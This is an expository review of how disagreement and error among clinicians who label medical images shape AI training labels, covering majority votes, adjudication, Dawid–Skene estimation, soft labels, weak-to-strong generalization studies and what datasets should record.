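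The perfect model also agrees with the readers more than they agree with each other. Two independent readers agree on 80.6% of the films (kappa 0.31), while the model agrees with each of them on 89% (kappa 0.53). When readers make independent mistakes at the same rates, the correlation between one reader and the truth (here 0.56) is the square root of the correlation between two readers (here 0.31). Agreement between readers therefore underestimates how well a model can predict even the readers' own labels.

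*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) describes agreement between people as "a human ceiling". Four people scored 168 images, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.53, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. An automatic judge reached 0.73 against their majority score. That comparison favours the judge, because a majority is less erratic than one person. But the judge's scores also correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, while each person's scores correlated at between 0.59 and 0.66 with the average of the other three. This does not show that the judge was right more often, because the only reference was the people's own scores.

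### When the reader's mistakes follow a pattern

The perfect result requires that the film contain enough information to settle the diagnosis and that nothing in it predict the reader's mistakes. Most of the labels for each kind of film must be right, and there must be enough films of each kind for that majority to show. The model must also not memorise individual labels. A model that memorised them and gave each new film the label of its closest match in the training set would be right 89% of the time.

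The model can do worse than the reader on a kind of pneumonia that she usually misses. Suppose 20 of the 100 pneumonias are behind the heart, and the reader finds 40% of those instead of 80%. The ideal output for them is now 0.4, which is below the cut-off, so the model misses all 20, whereas she finds 8. The model is still more accurate overall, getting 980 patients right to her 882, but a patient with pneumonia behind the heart would be better off with the reader. With the cut-off, the model never makes a mistake that she makes less than half the time, and always makes one that she makes more than half the time.

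The ceiling would be real if all her original 110 mistakes followed a pattern, for instance if she always missed pneumonia behind the heart and always mistook old scars for pneumonia. An ideal model would then copy every mistake and be right 89% of the time. This may be why the noun phrase systems stayed so close to their annotators, since someone who misunderstands where a noun phrase ends will probably put the boundary in the wrong place every time.

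Clinicians make both random and systematic mistakes. The pathologists in the Breast Pathology Study often contradicted their own earlier readings of atypia, so a model would have a lot of random variation to average out. But on slides that the expert panel called atypia, the pathologists chose that diagnosis only 13 percentage points more often than a milder one, on average. On some of those slides, a milder diagnosis was probably more common, and a model would learn to give that diagnosis.

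### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many random labelling mistakes a network could tolerate. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added many more with random labels. Some of the random labels were right by chance, and the third column of the table accounts for this.

| Images | Random labels per correct one | Share of labels that were right | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images |
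|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 11% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | over 70% (right answer among the top five guesses) |

Most of the added images were repeats of the correctly labelled ones, which might have made the labels harder to memorise. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a test in which every randomly labelled digit was a new image, and got essentially the same results. They attribute this to random labels pushing the network's parameters in different directions and roughly cancelling out, while the correct labels push in a consistent direction. The networks also stayed accurate when the wrong labels favoured particular classes, as long as the correct label was still the most common by at least a small margin.

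This tolerance requires more data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000, or 510,000 images in all. That helps to explain why Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found in 2016 that errors rose steadily as they randomised more labels. They replaced correct labels with random ones, which left fewer correct labels, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. For a given number of images, clean labels always gave better results.

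In all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the image's true class. None simulated a labeller who fails on a recognisable kind of image within a class, such as pneumonia behind the heart.

### Learning from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied labels with more realistic mistakes. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the supervisor, stood in for the fallible person. They trained the supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

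In one experiment, a student model learned from labels produced by AlexNet, a 2012 image network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet test images correctly. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

With language models, the share of the gap recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer.

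The students could do this partly because of what they had learned before they saw the supervisor's labels. The student in the ImageNet experiment had already trained on unlabelled images, so it could tell many kinds of object apart and mainly had to learn their names. Unlike averaging out random mistakes, this earlier learning can help even when the mistakes are not random.

Burns and colleagues remark that with unlimited data, a student trained in this way should copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. A supervisor model with fixed parameters always gives the same answer to the same input, so all its mistakes are in principle predictable. In the running example, more data instead bring the model closer to the truth, because the reader's random slips are unpredictable. The students showed signs of copying even with limited data. On the language tasks, they would have recovered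 about 15 percentage points more of the gap if training had stopped at the best moment, but identifying that moment would have required the correct labels.

They also varied the pattern of mistakes while keeping their number the same. In one test on science questions, they set up the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student did hardly any better than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In an extreme version, they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each question. The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

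Human labellers might be harder to surpass than the small models that acted as supervisors in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may easily imitate people's mistakes because they learn from so much human writing, whereas the students in the experiments had no such training in imitating small models.

Later theory supports parts of this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error for classification tasks and concludes that the supervisor must be good and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

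### Learning from many people

When several people label a dataset, a model has another way to surpass them, because their mistakes may differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language models to predict the next move, using only games on the public chess site lichess.org between players rated below a certain level. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program at three levels of strength.

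The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, but only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. A model that picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities repeated the blunders of the players it was trained on about as often as they made them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the average behaviour of a group of equally represented experts cannot beat the best of them. Choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote among the players, and serves the same purpose as the 0.5 cut-off for the X-rays. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where choosing this move made a large difference.

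The model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. In common positions, these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble an erratic player rated 2,000. If clinicians are similar, experienced specialists' labels would be more accurate than trainees' labels but would leave a model less room to improve on them. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

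In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and their mistakes were independent. A model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When independent mistakes are spread across many possible wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common one without having a majority.

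Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote cannot remove. A model can still do better than each of its sources if people contribute more on the subjects they know best. In the running example, suppose a second reader never misses pneumonia behind the heart and labels 60% of the films that show it, while the first reader always misses it and labels the other 40%. The ideal output for these films is then 0.6, and the model finds all 20 cases. If the second reader labelled only 40% of these films, the model would find none of the cases.

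### Images that models and dermatologists both get wrong

Better labels cannot help if the image lacks the information needed to determine the answer. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for such images in a public collection of dermatoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) with eight possible diagnoses. They trained networks of five designs and tested them on images held back from training. All five designs failed on the same 823 images. If each network's mistakes had fallen on images at random, all five would have failed on between 0 and 3 of the same images.

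Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Where there was a clear majority diagnosis, it matched the label for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the easy ones.

The networks had probably not learned these mistakes from dermatologists' labels. Cino and colleagues could trace the label's source for 254 of the difficult images, and microscopic examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. So networks trained largely on tissue diagnoses struggled with the same images as people who judged by eye, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the images themselves.

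Missing information explains part of it. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and poor images were more common in the difficult group. But if missing detail were the only problem, their answers should have been scattered. On the easy images, the kappa between their majority diagnosis and the tissue label was 0.61, and the kappa among the dermatologists was 0.46. On the difficult images, these fell to 0.08 and 0.28. The dermatologists agreed with one another more than with the tissue diagnosis on the difficult images, so some of those lesions probably looked like a different condition.

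The way the images were chosen would produce some shared error even among ideal judges. Suppose 100 lesions look exactly alike, but 90 are harmless moles and 10 are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The best answer for all of them is "mole". The 10 melanomas would then enter the difficult group, and every dermatologist who gave the best answer would be wrong about all 10. No network could do better from the photographs alone, even with perfect labels.

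Some of the difficult images may have contained information that the networks failed to use. The dermatologists recognised 31 of 58 melanomas that every network had missed. But they also diagnosed melanoma in 33 of the 94 other difficult lesions, so they may have succeeded partly because they were sensibly ready to suspect cancer.

These results show a risk of using clinicians' opinions as labels. Experienced dermatologists also failed on the images that the networks got wrong, so the dermatologists' mistakes were partly predictable from the image. If a developer had used their majority diagnoses as labels, about 70% of the labels for these difficult images would have been wrong, and a model could have learned any pattern in those errors. Tissue diagnoses would be better labels, but the networks trained on them still failed on these images. Cino and colleagues found no meaningful improvement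 when they added each patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body.

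## How should conflicting judgements become labels?

A dataset usually allows only one label per case, even when several clinicians have judged the case. If they disagree, the developer needs a rule for turning their judgements into one label. She can count votes, ask a senior colleague to decide, have the clinicians discuss the case until they agree, or estimate how much to trust each clinician. These rules differ in cost, and each discards some of what the clinicians reported.

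Many developers devote few resources to this stage. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) looked at the evidence behind 36 AI products for analysing images of the eye, all approved for use in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure the products' diagnostic accuracy. Of these datasets, 29 (17%) had one grader, 43 (26%) had two, and 41 (25%) had three or more. The studies did not give the number of graders for the other 54 (32%). The methods for settling disagreements varied as much as the number of graders.

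### Counting votes

The cheapest method is to use one reader, which gave the running example its 20 misses and 90 false alarms. Suppose instead that three readers label every film and the majority decides. Each has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) as before, and they make mistakes independently. The vote is right if all three readers are right or if exactly two are:

sensitivity of the vote = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

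specificity of the vote = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The labels now miss about 10 cases of pneumonia and contain about 25 false alarms, so 78% of the positive labels are right instead of 47%.

The developer can get the same quality for less money if the third reader looks only at the 194 films on which the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot change the result where they agree. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes another way to save readings, in which a set of retinal photographs passed from one ophthalmologist to the next until each photograph had three consistent grades. For a yes-or-no question, stopping at three matching answers gives the same result as polling five readers, but in the running example it takes about 3,350 readings instead of 5,000.

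| Rule | Readings needed | Pneumonias labelled positive (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Majority of three | 3,000 | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two readers, equally good third for disputes | 2,194 | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two readers, perfect third for disputes | 2,194 | 96 | 9 | 91% |
| First answer to get three votes | about 3,350 | 94 | 8 | 92% |

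All these figures assume that the readers make mistakes independently. If the three readers share a teacher and all her habits, they vote the same way on every film, and the developer pays three times as much for labels that are no better than one reader's. If half of each reader's mistakes are common to all three and the other half are independent, the vote finds 87 of the 100 pneumonias and raises 52 false alarms, so 63% of the positive labels are right. Adding more readers would remove most of the remaining independent mistakes but none of the shared ones.

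Trying to recruit better graders can make their mistakes more alike. Twenty-one people graded the retinal photographs that went from grader to grader. Each had qualified by agreeing with one experienced ophthalmologist on 180 test images, with a kappa of at least 0.70. A test like this keeps out careless people, but it also favours graders who share that ophthalmologist's habits. Choosing labellers whose grades a model can easily learn similarly favours those who make consistent mistakes.

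A vote may produce no majority when there are more than two possible answers. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes on the five-step scale, and the researchers excluded any eye that received three different grades. That removes some of the hardest cases from the test, although a clinic would still have to deal with them.

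A panel can also force a majority. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, seven panellists chose between no pneumonia and three types of pneumonia (viral, typical bacterial and atypical bacterial). If most chose pneumonia but disagreed about the type, those who had chosen "no pneumonia" had to pick a type. Suppose three saw no pneumonia, two saw viral pneumonia, and one chose each bacterial type. If the three who saw no pneumonia then picked "viral", the final label would be viral pneumonia, which only two of the seven had originally chosen. The panellists also recorded how certain they were, but the final label leaves this out.

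Some studies use the program under test to decide which labels to review. Ong and colleagues found single-grader studies in which another expert reviewed only the cases where the program and the grader disagreed. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, if the program and a regional grader agreed on an image that no specialist panel had reviewed, their shared grade became the reference. Any mistake they shared would then count as correct for both. A program trained on similar graders' labels could easily share some of their mistakes.

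### Arbitration and discussion

Asking a more experienced person to settle disputes can give better labels than an equal vote. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded retinal photographs separately, and a senior ophthalmologist made the final decision when they differed. This saves the ophthalmologist time but leaves uncorrected any mistake that both optometrists made. In the running example, even a perfect arbiter would leave 4 missed pneumonias and 9 false alarms.

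The benefit also depends on the senior person's skill. If the arbiter in the running example had trained the first reader and sided with her in every dispute, the final labels would be the first reader's labels. Only 47% of the positive labels would then be right, even though the dataset's description would mention two readers and an expert arbiter.

In adjudication by discussion, the readers first work alone, then examine the disputed cases together until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), an early Google study of diabetic retinopathy, tested this method. Three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then discussed every image they had graded differently. The study treated their final consensus as the correct grade and compared it with each specialist's initial grade.

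Individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the images that the consensus graded as moderate or worse retinopathy. A majority vote of their first grades found 88%, or 185 of 210. All had a specificity of at least 99%. The discussions changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 gradable images, 97 of them to a more serious grade, so specialists working alone evidently missed signs of disease more often than they saw signs that weren't there.

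The vote's 88% is close to the 87% expected if three readers with these sensitivities made independent mistakes. But this does not show that their mistakes were independent, because the specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed. If all three missed the same sign, the consensus label was "healthy" and the study counted all three as right.

Three ophthalmologists also graded the images, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus 193 times. A retina specialist reviewed these discrepancies and attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the earliest visible sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like a lesion. A colleague can correct mistakes like these by pointing at the image.

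Other disputes were about the scale. The specialists found that the standard definitions did not settle whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so they agreed on more precise ones, and many of their disagreements disappeared. They said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. The discussions therefore corrected oversights and also replaced three slightly different versions of the scale with one that other specialists might not use.

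The training set contained more than 1.6 million images, so adjudicating every one would have been very expensive. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only another 3,737, which they used to choose between versions of their model. They measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the AUC rose from 0.942 for their earlier model to 0.986. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the earlier model's AUC as 0.934.

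Adjudication was only one cause of this improvement. The new model also had more training images, a newer design and sharper images. Sharper images alone raised the AUC from 0.942 to 0.960.

The adjudicated labels did help the developers see which changes worked. For detecting any retinopathy, including mild cases, larger images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by only about 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote. A microaneurysm covers about one pixel in the original small images and nearly seven in the larger ones. The majority vote had missed many mild cases, so detecting them would presumably have lowered a model's score against it.

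Discussion can give some panel members more influence than others, which a vote avoids. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, one member of a three-person panel felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, perhaps because one expert had less clinical experience, even though a facilitator was there to make sure everyone spoke. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, which is about panels that assess animal welfare, warns that a group's consensus may really be the view of its most domineering members. It describes a safeguard used by some panels, whose members score each case alone, discuss the scores, and then report the median without having to agree.

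The Canadian pneumonia panel let dissenters argue in writing and required them to conform if the majority had not changed its mind after seven days. Arguing in writing limits the influence of outspoken members, but the final label still looks unanimous.

*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* also cites a report that a majority vote after separate assessments is about as accurate as a forced consensus. In Krause and colleagues' study, by contrast, the vote missed 12% of the cases that discussion identified. Both findings could be right, because discussion should help most when someone has overlooked a visible detail, such as a microaneurysm, and less when the experts have seen the same evidence but weigh it differently. Krause and colleagues also judged the vote against the grades reached by discussion, which biases the comparison in favour of discussion.

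A carefully reached consensus is still a judgement. Minagar plans an apraxia system that would learn from experts' scores. He recommends treating expert consensus as a reference standard and also checking the system against independent evidence, such as how patients manage everyday tasks and where their brain injuries are.

### Estimating each reader's error rates

A simple vote gives a careless reader as much weight as an excellent one. Better readers should count for more, but measuring readers' error rates seems to require the correct answers, which the developer lacks. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the error rates and the correct answers together. Their motivating case was patient records, in which several doctors may have noted different answers to the same question.

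The easiest part to follow is what happens if the error rates are already known. Suppose that two of the three readers in the running example call a film positive and the third calls it negative. The prevalence of pneumonia is 10%, so Bayes' rule gives

P(pneumonia | +, +, −) = (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0128 / 0.0209 = 61%

With one positive vote and two negative ones, the probability of pneumonia is 4%. Three positive votes give 98%, and three negative votes give 0.1%. A majority vote puts films with two positive votes (61%) in the same class as films with three (98%), although four in ten of the films with two positive votes come from patients without pneumonia.

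Without the error rates, the method starts from a guess and improves it, as *DAiSEE* (2016) sets out in four steps:

1. Guess the true state of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each reader's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each true state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the running example, all three readers would call about 52 films positive. Two of them would call another 63 positive, one would call 228 positive, and none would call the other 657 positive. The majority vote therefore gives 115 positive films. Each reader called about 94 of those positive, which suggests a sensitivity of 82%, and about 76 of the other 885, which suggests a specificity of 91%. Both figures are a little too high because we are comparing each reader with a majority vote that includes her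 own.

With these estimates, a film with two positive votes has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia. In the next round, each such film counts as 0.7 of a pneumonia case instead of a whole one, and the estimated prevalence drops from 11.5% to 10.7%. Further rounds of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", bring the figures to the true values of 80%, 90% and 10%.

When all the readers are equally good, the method gives the same labels as a majority vote. It can give different labels when some readers are more accurate than others. If the third reader had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, a film that she called negative and the other two called positive would have only a 26% chance of showing pneumonia, so the method would label it negative.

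For a yes-or-no question, the method needs at least three readers unless it has outside information. Two readers can produce four combinations of answers, which gives three independent counts, but there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so many different sets of error rates would fit the data equally well. Three readers produce seven independent counts for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two AI classifiers, and added outside information by starting from 400 items labelled by people and assuming that the classifiers were usually right.

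That kind of assumption is always necessary, because the votes alone cannot establish which of the two groups of films shows pneumonia. The votes could look exactly the same if every reader were wrong more often than right.

The standard model also assumes that readers' answers are independent once the patient's true state is fixed, meaning that one reader's answer carries no information about another's. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) states this assumption along with the model, and uses the method to combine programs that detect seizures in newborn babies. Readers who have never met still violate the assumption if they all find the same films difficult.

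The consequences can be worse than with a simple vote. If all three readers share the same habits, they agree on every film, and the method estimates that each has a sensitivity and specificity of 100% and that 17% of the patients have pneumonia. If two readers share their habits and the third is independent, the best fit gives the pair a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. The third reader, who is just as accurate as the other two, gets an estimated sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 88%. A developer who trusted these estimates might dismiss the only reader who could expose the others' mistakes.

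The model also assumes that every case has a true state, which is reasonable for a broken bone. *DAiSEE* applied the model to people's ratings, on a four-step scale, of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated someone in a video seemed. The calculation gives a most likely answer for each video whether or not there is a true boundary between "low" and "high" boredom, and it would do the same for borderline plasma cells.

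### Learning from the cases on which two methods agree

A Dawid–Skene model uses only the votes, not the image or measurements they refer to. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* (Gutierrez and Papa, 2026) uses both the votes and the underlying data. The method is for settling disagreements between two instruments, such as a new monitor and the bedside scale used to check it, but the reasoning would also apply to two readers.

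They start with the cases on which the two instruments agree. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 72.25% of cases and both are wrong in 2.25%. The share of wrong answers among the agreed cases is therefore

0.15² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 3%

One study trains five different kinds of model on the cases where the human judgements agree, using other measurements of the same patients. The five models then vote on each disputed case.

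Gutierrez and Papa first tested EBLA on 569 breast samples with known tissue diagnoses. They made two copies of the diagnoses and flipped 15% of each at random. EBLA raised the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 97%. When one copy had 30% errors and the other 20%, accuracy rose from 80%, the level of the better copy, to 94%. EBLA did better than Cleanlab, the confident learning software, by about one percentage point when there were few errors and three or four when there were many. All these errors were random, which is the easiest kind to remove.

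They then applied the method to 45 patients on ventilators who could not say whether they felt breathless. A nurse or doctor can use a standard scale to judge breathlessness from a patient's behaviour, and a computer can estimate from the ventilator's readings how hard the patient is working to breathe. The two methods agreed on 227 of 281 occasions. In 27 of the 54 disagreements, the computer's estimate indicated breathlessness and the scale did not. The five models agreed with the scale in 14 of these, on the grounds that the computer had probably overestimated the patient's effort. Gutierrez and Papa reclassified those 14 as correct negatives and still counted the other 40 disagreements as errors, so the computer's reported accuracy rose from 81% to 86%.

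That rise does not show that the computer's estimate was better than it first seemed. If the estimate was too high in those 14 cases, the computer's original answers were wrong, and reclassifying them counts its mistakes as correct. The calculation also cannot lower the accuracy, because each dispute either stays an error or becomes a correct answer. Reclassifying half of the 54 disputes at random would have raised the figure to about 90%. The models also relied heavily on peak airway pressure, and the computer's estimate comes from airway pressure and flow, so the models' evidence was closer to the computer's side of the dispute. Gutierrez and Papa present EBLA as a way to find out how much errors in the reference might matter, to be read alongside the original result.

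The method has a further weakness when a disease is rare. Two independent readers in the running example agree on 806 films and are both wrong on 13 of them, an error rate of 1.6%. But 9 of those mistakes are among the 73 films that both call positive, so 12% of the agreed pneumonia cases are false. If both readers always miss pneumonia behind the heart, those films enter the training set labelled as healthy, and the models learn to repeat the mistake.

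### Should a split vote become one answer?

All these methods treat disagreement as a defect to remove. Aroyo and Welty (2015) objected to this in *Truth Is a Lie*, which draws on their work with people who marked medical relations in sentences, such as whether a drug treats or causes a condition. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, including that each case has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that one expert is enough. They argued that disagreement can show that a sentence is ambiguous or that the categories are badly drawn. If the developer writes stricter instructions until everybody agrees, the ambiguity remains but the dataset no longer shows it.

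In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labellers that may be legitimate, and urged researchers to account for these differences when collecting data and when training and testing models. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguished a weak and a strong form of this approach. In the weak form, developers collect several people's judgements but may still combine them into one label before training, while in the strong form they keep the judgements separate throughout.

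One way to preserve conflicting judgements is to train on soft labels, which give a probability for each possible answer. If two of three readers see pneumonia on a chest X-ray, its soft label for pneumonia is 0.67. The cross-entropy loss accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1, so training moves the model's prediction towards 0.67. If all three readers see pneumonia on another X-ray, its label is 1, so the model can learn that the two X-rays differ.

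But the share of positive votes is not the probability that the patient has the disease. With the error rates in the running example, a film with one positive vote out of three has a soft label of 0.33 but only a 4% chance of showing pneumonia. The difference comes from false alarms, which are common because so many of the patients are healthy. For films whose true probability of pneumonia is p, the average vote share is 0.1 + 0.7p, the same as with one reader. Majority-vote labels average 0.028 + 0.868p, which is closer to p for most values of p. If the aim is to find out who has pneumonia, the majority vote can therefore be a better training target than the vote share, at least when the readers' disagreements are mostly mistakes.

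Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, tested soft labels for a different purpose, predicting when a model is likely to be wrong. They trained one group of models on ordinary labels, then trained copies of those models further on the experts' votes. The disagreement between the original models measured how much they had yet to learn, and the copies estimated how ambiguous each case was. The researchers added these two measures to get an uncertainty score, and a clinic could send the highest-scoring cases to a person.

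They tried this on four tasks: detecting clumping in blood samples, outlining nodules in lung scans, outlining parts of the retina, and answering questions about medical research. For each task, they removed the most uncertain cases (or parts of an image) step by step and measured how far the model's performance on the rest fell short of what a perfect uncertainty score would have achieved. Compared with the best method that did not use expert votes, soft labels reduced this shortfall by about 45% for the blood samples, 34% for the retinas, 9% for the questions and 7% for the lungs. The results show that experts' disagreements contain useful information about which cases are difficult, but the comparison did not measure whether soft labels make the diagnoses themselves more accurate.

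Six experts had labelled the blood samples. When Khalin and colleagues used their votes directly as a measure of ambiguity, the three most accurate experts gave better results than all six, and all six gave only slightly better results than the most accurate one alone. If every disagreement carried information about the sample, leaving out the weaker labellers should not have helped, so some of the disagreement was evidently just error.

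The main reason for caution about preserving disagreement is that three readers' answers are weak evidence of whether a film is ambiguous. Suppose every film in the running example clearly shows whether the patient has pneumonia, so that every wrong answer is a slip. Three readers would still split on 291 of the 1,000 films. If a film is instead so ambiguous that half of all competent radiologists would call it positive, three readers will still agree about it one time in four. To estimate the share of radiologists who would call such a film positive to within ten percentage points, a developer would need about 96 of them.

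Asking the same readers again is cheaper and more informative. If a reader changes her answer the second time, her first answer was probably a slip or a guess. If two readers disagree and each repeats her original answer, they may be applying different standards. Much of the disagreement about atypia in breast biopsies would not count as a difference in standards, because the pathologists so often contradicted themselves.

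A second objection, that a doctor cannot give a patient 0.67 of a course of antibiotics, is true of the treatment decision, but that decision does not have to be built into the label. If failing to treat a pneumonia is four times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 20%. Another hospital with different patients might choose 10%. Doctors at either hospital can apply their threshold to a sound estimate, such as 61% or 4%, but they cannot recover that estimate from a label of 1 or 0.

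Probabilities do not suit every disagreement, however. If one doctor diagnoses sepsis by the 1991 definition and another rejects it by the 2016 definition, a soft label of 0.5 wrongly suggests doubt about a patient whose condition both doctors understand. Two labels, one for each definition, would record what they know. But if a doctor missed a microaneurysm, the developer should correct the label once somebody points it out. How to treat a split vote therefore depends on its cause, which developers can rarely tell from the votes alone.

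### What a dataset should record

Högberg and colleagues observe that there is still no standard way to document the choices behind a set of labels or to compare the effects of different choices. They cite publicly available MRI datasets of brain and body scans whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. A model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

Ong and colleagues found similar gaps in the descriptions of the people who label images of the eye. Of the 167 datasets, 141 came with some description of the graders, but it usually gave only their profession. Many studies called the graders "trained", "experienced" or "expert" without giving their years of experience or saying whether they had done this task before.

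The problems described above suggest what a later user needs to know.

| What to record | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|
| The definition of each condition, with its date and any rules the readers added | Check that two datasets use the same definition |
| Each reader's profession, experience, training and code number | Look for readers with similar habits or unusual error rates |
| What the readers could see, such as earlier films, patient history or a program's output | Judge whether they had the evidence needed, and whether they worked independently |
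| Every reader's first answer, including "unsure" and "unreadable" | Recalculate the labels by another rule |
| Repeat readings of some cases | Separate slips from lasting differences of opinion |
| Who settled disputes, how, and which labels changed | See how much depended on rank or discussion |
| Which cases the developer removed, and why | Judge whether the remaining cases are easier than those in a clinic |

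Even a careful project can define a label differently across datasets, and readers can learn this only from such records. Krause and colleagues identified diabetic macular oedema by looking for fatty deposits near the centre of the retina. They counted deposits within two optic disc widths of the centre in the images used to choose between models, but only those within one width in the final test images. They stated the difference in a note to a table, and anyone who pooled the two sets without reading it would mix labels based on two definitions.

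The readers' first answers are probably the most useful item to keep, and keeping them costs almost nothing because the developer has already paid for them. A later researcher could use all 3,000 votes from the running example to calculate majority labels or soft labels, or to estimate each reader's error rates. She could not tell which films the readers had disagreed about if the developer had kept only the 1,000 majority labels.

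## Can tests and outcomes replace clinicians' judgements as labels?

Voting, discussion and statistical weighting all start from readers' opinions, so none of them can correct a mistake that every reader makes. A developer can instead take labels from evidence the readers lacked, such as a more revealing test, a tissue sample, the later course of the illness or the patient's own account. These labels also have limits.

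| Source of the label | What it measures | Who gets it | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger test, such as a CT scan | Signs of disease that the first test shows poorly | Patients whose doctor orders it | Somebody reads the result |
| Biopsy | How a sample of tissue looks | Patients with a suspicious finding | A pathologist reads the slide |
| Follow-up | Disease that appears later | Patients who stay in contact with the hospital | Doctors decide whom to examine again and what to diagnose |
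| Death | Whether and when the patient died | Nearly everyone, where there is a register | Almost none for the date, but a doctor decides the cause |
| Patient's report | What the patient feels | Patients whom somebody asks | The patient chooses the score |

### Stronger tests

A CT scan, which shows the lungs in slices, is an obvious source of better labels for chest X-rays. In *Early Chest Computed Tomography Scan to Assist Diagnosis* (2015), Claessens and colleagues gave both tests to 319 emergency patients with suspected pneumonia. The scan showed signs of pneumonia in a third of the patients whose X-ray had looked clear, and ruled out pneumonia in about 30% of those whose X-ray had seemed to show it. But a radiologist has to read the scan too, and a white patch on it can have causes other than infection.

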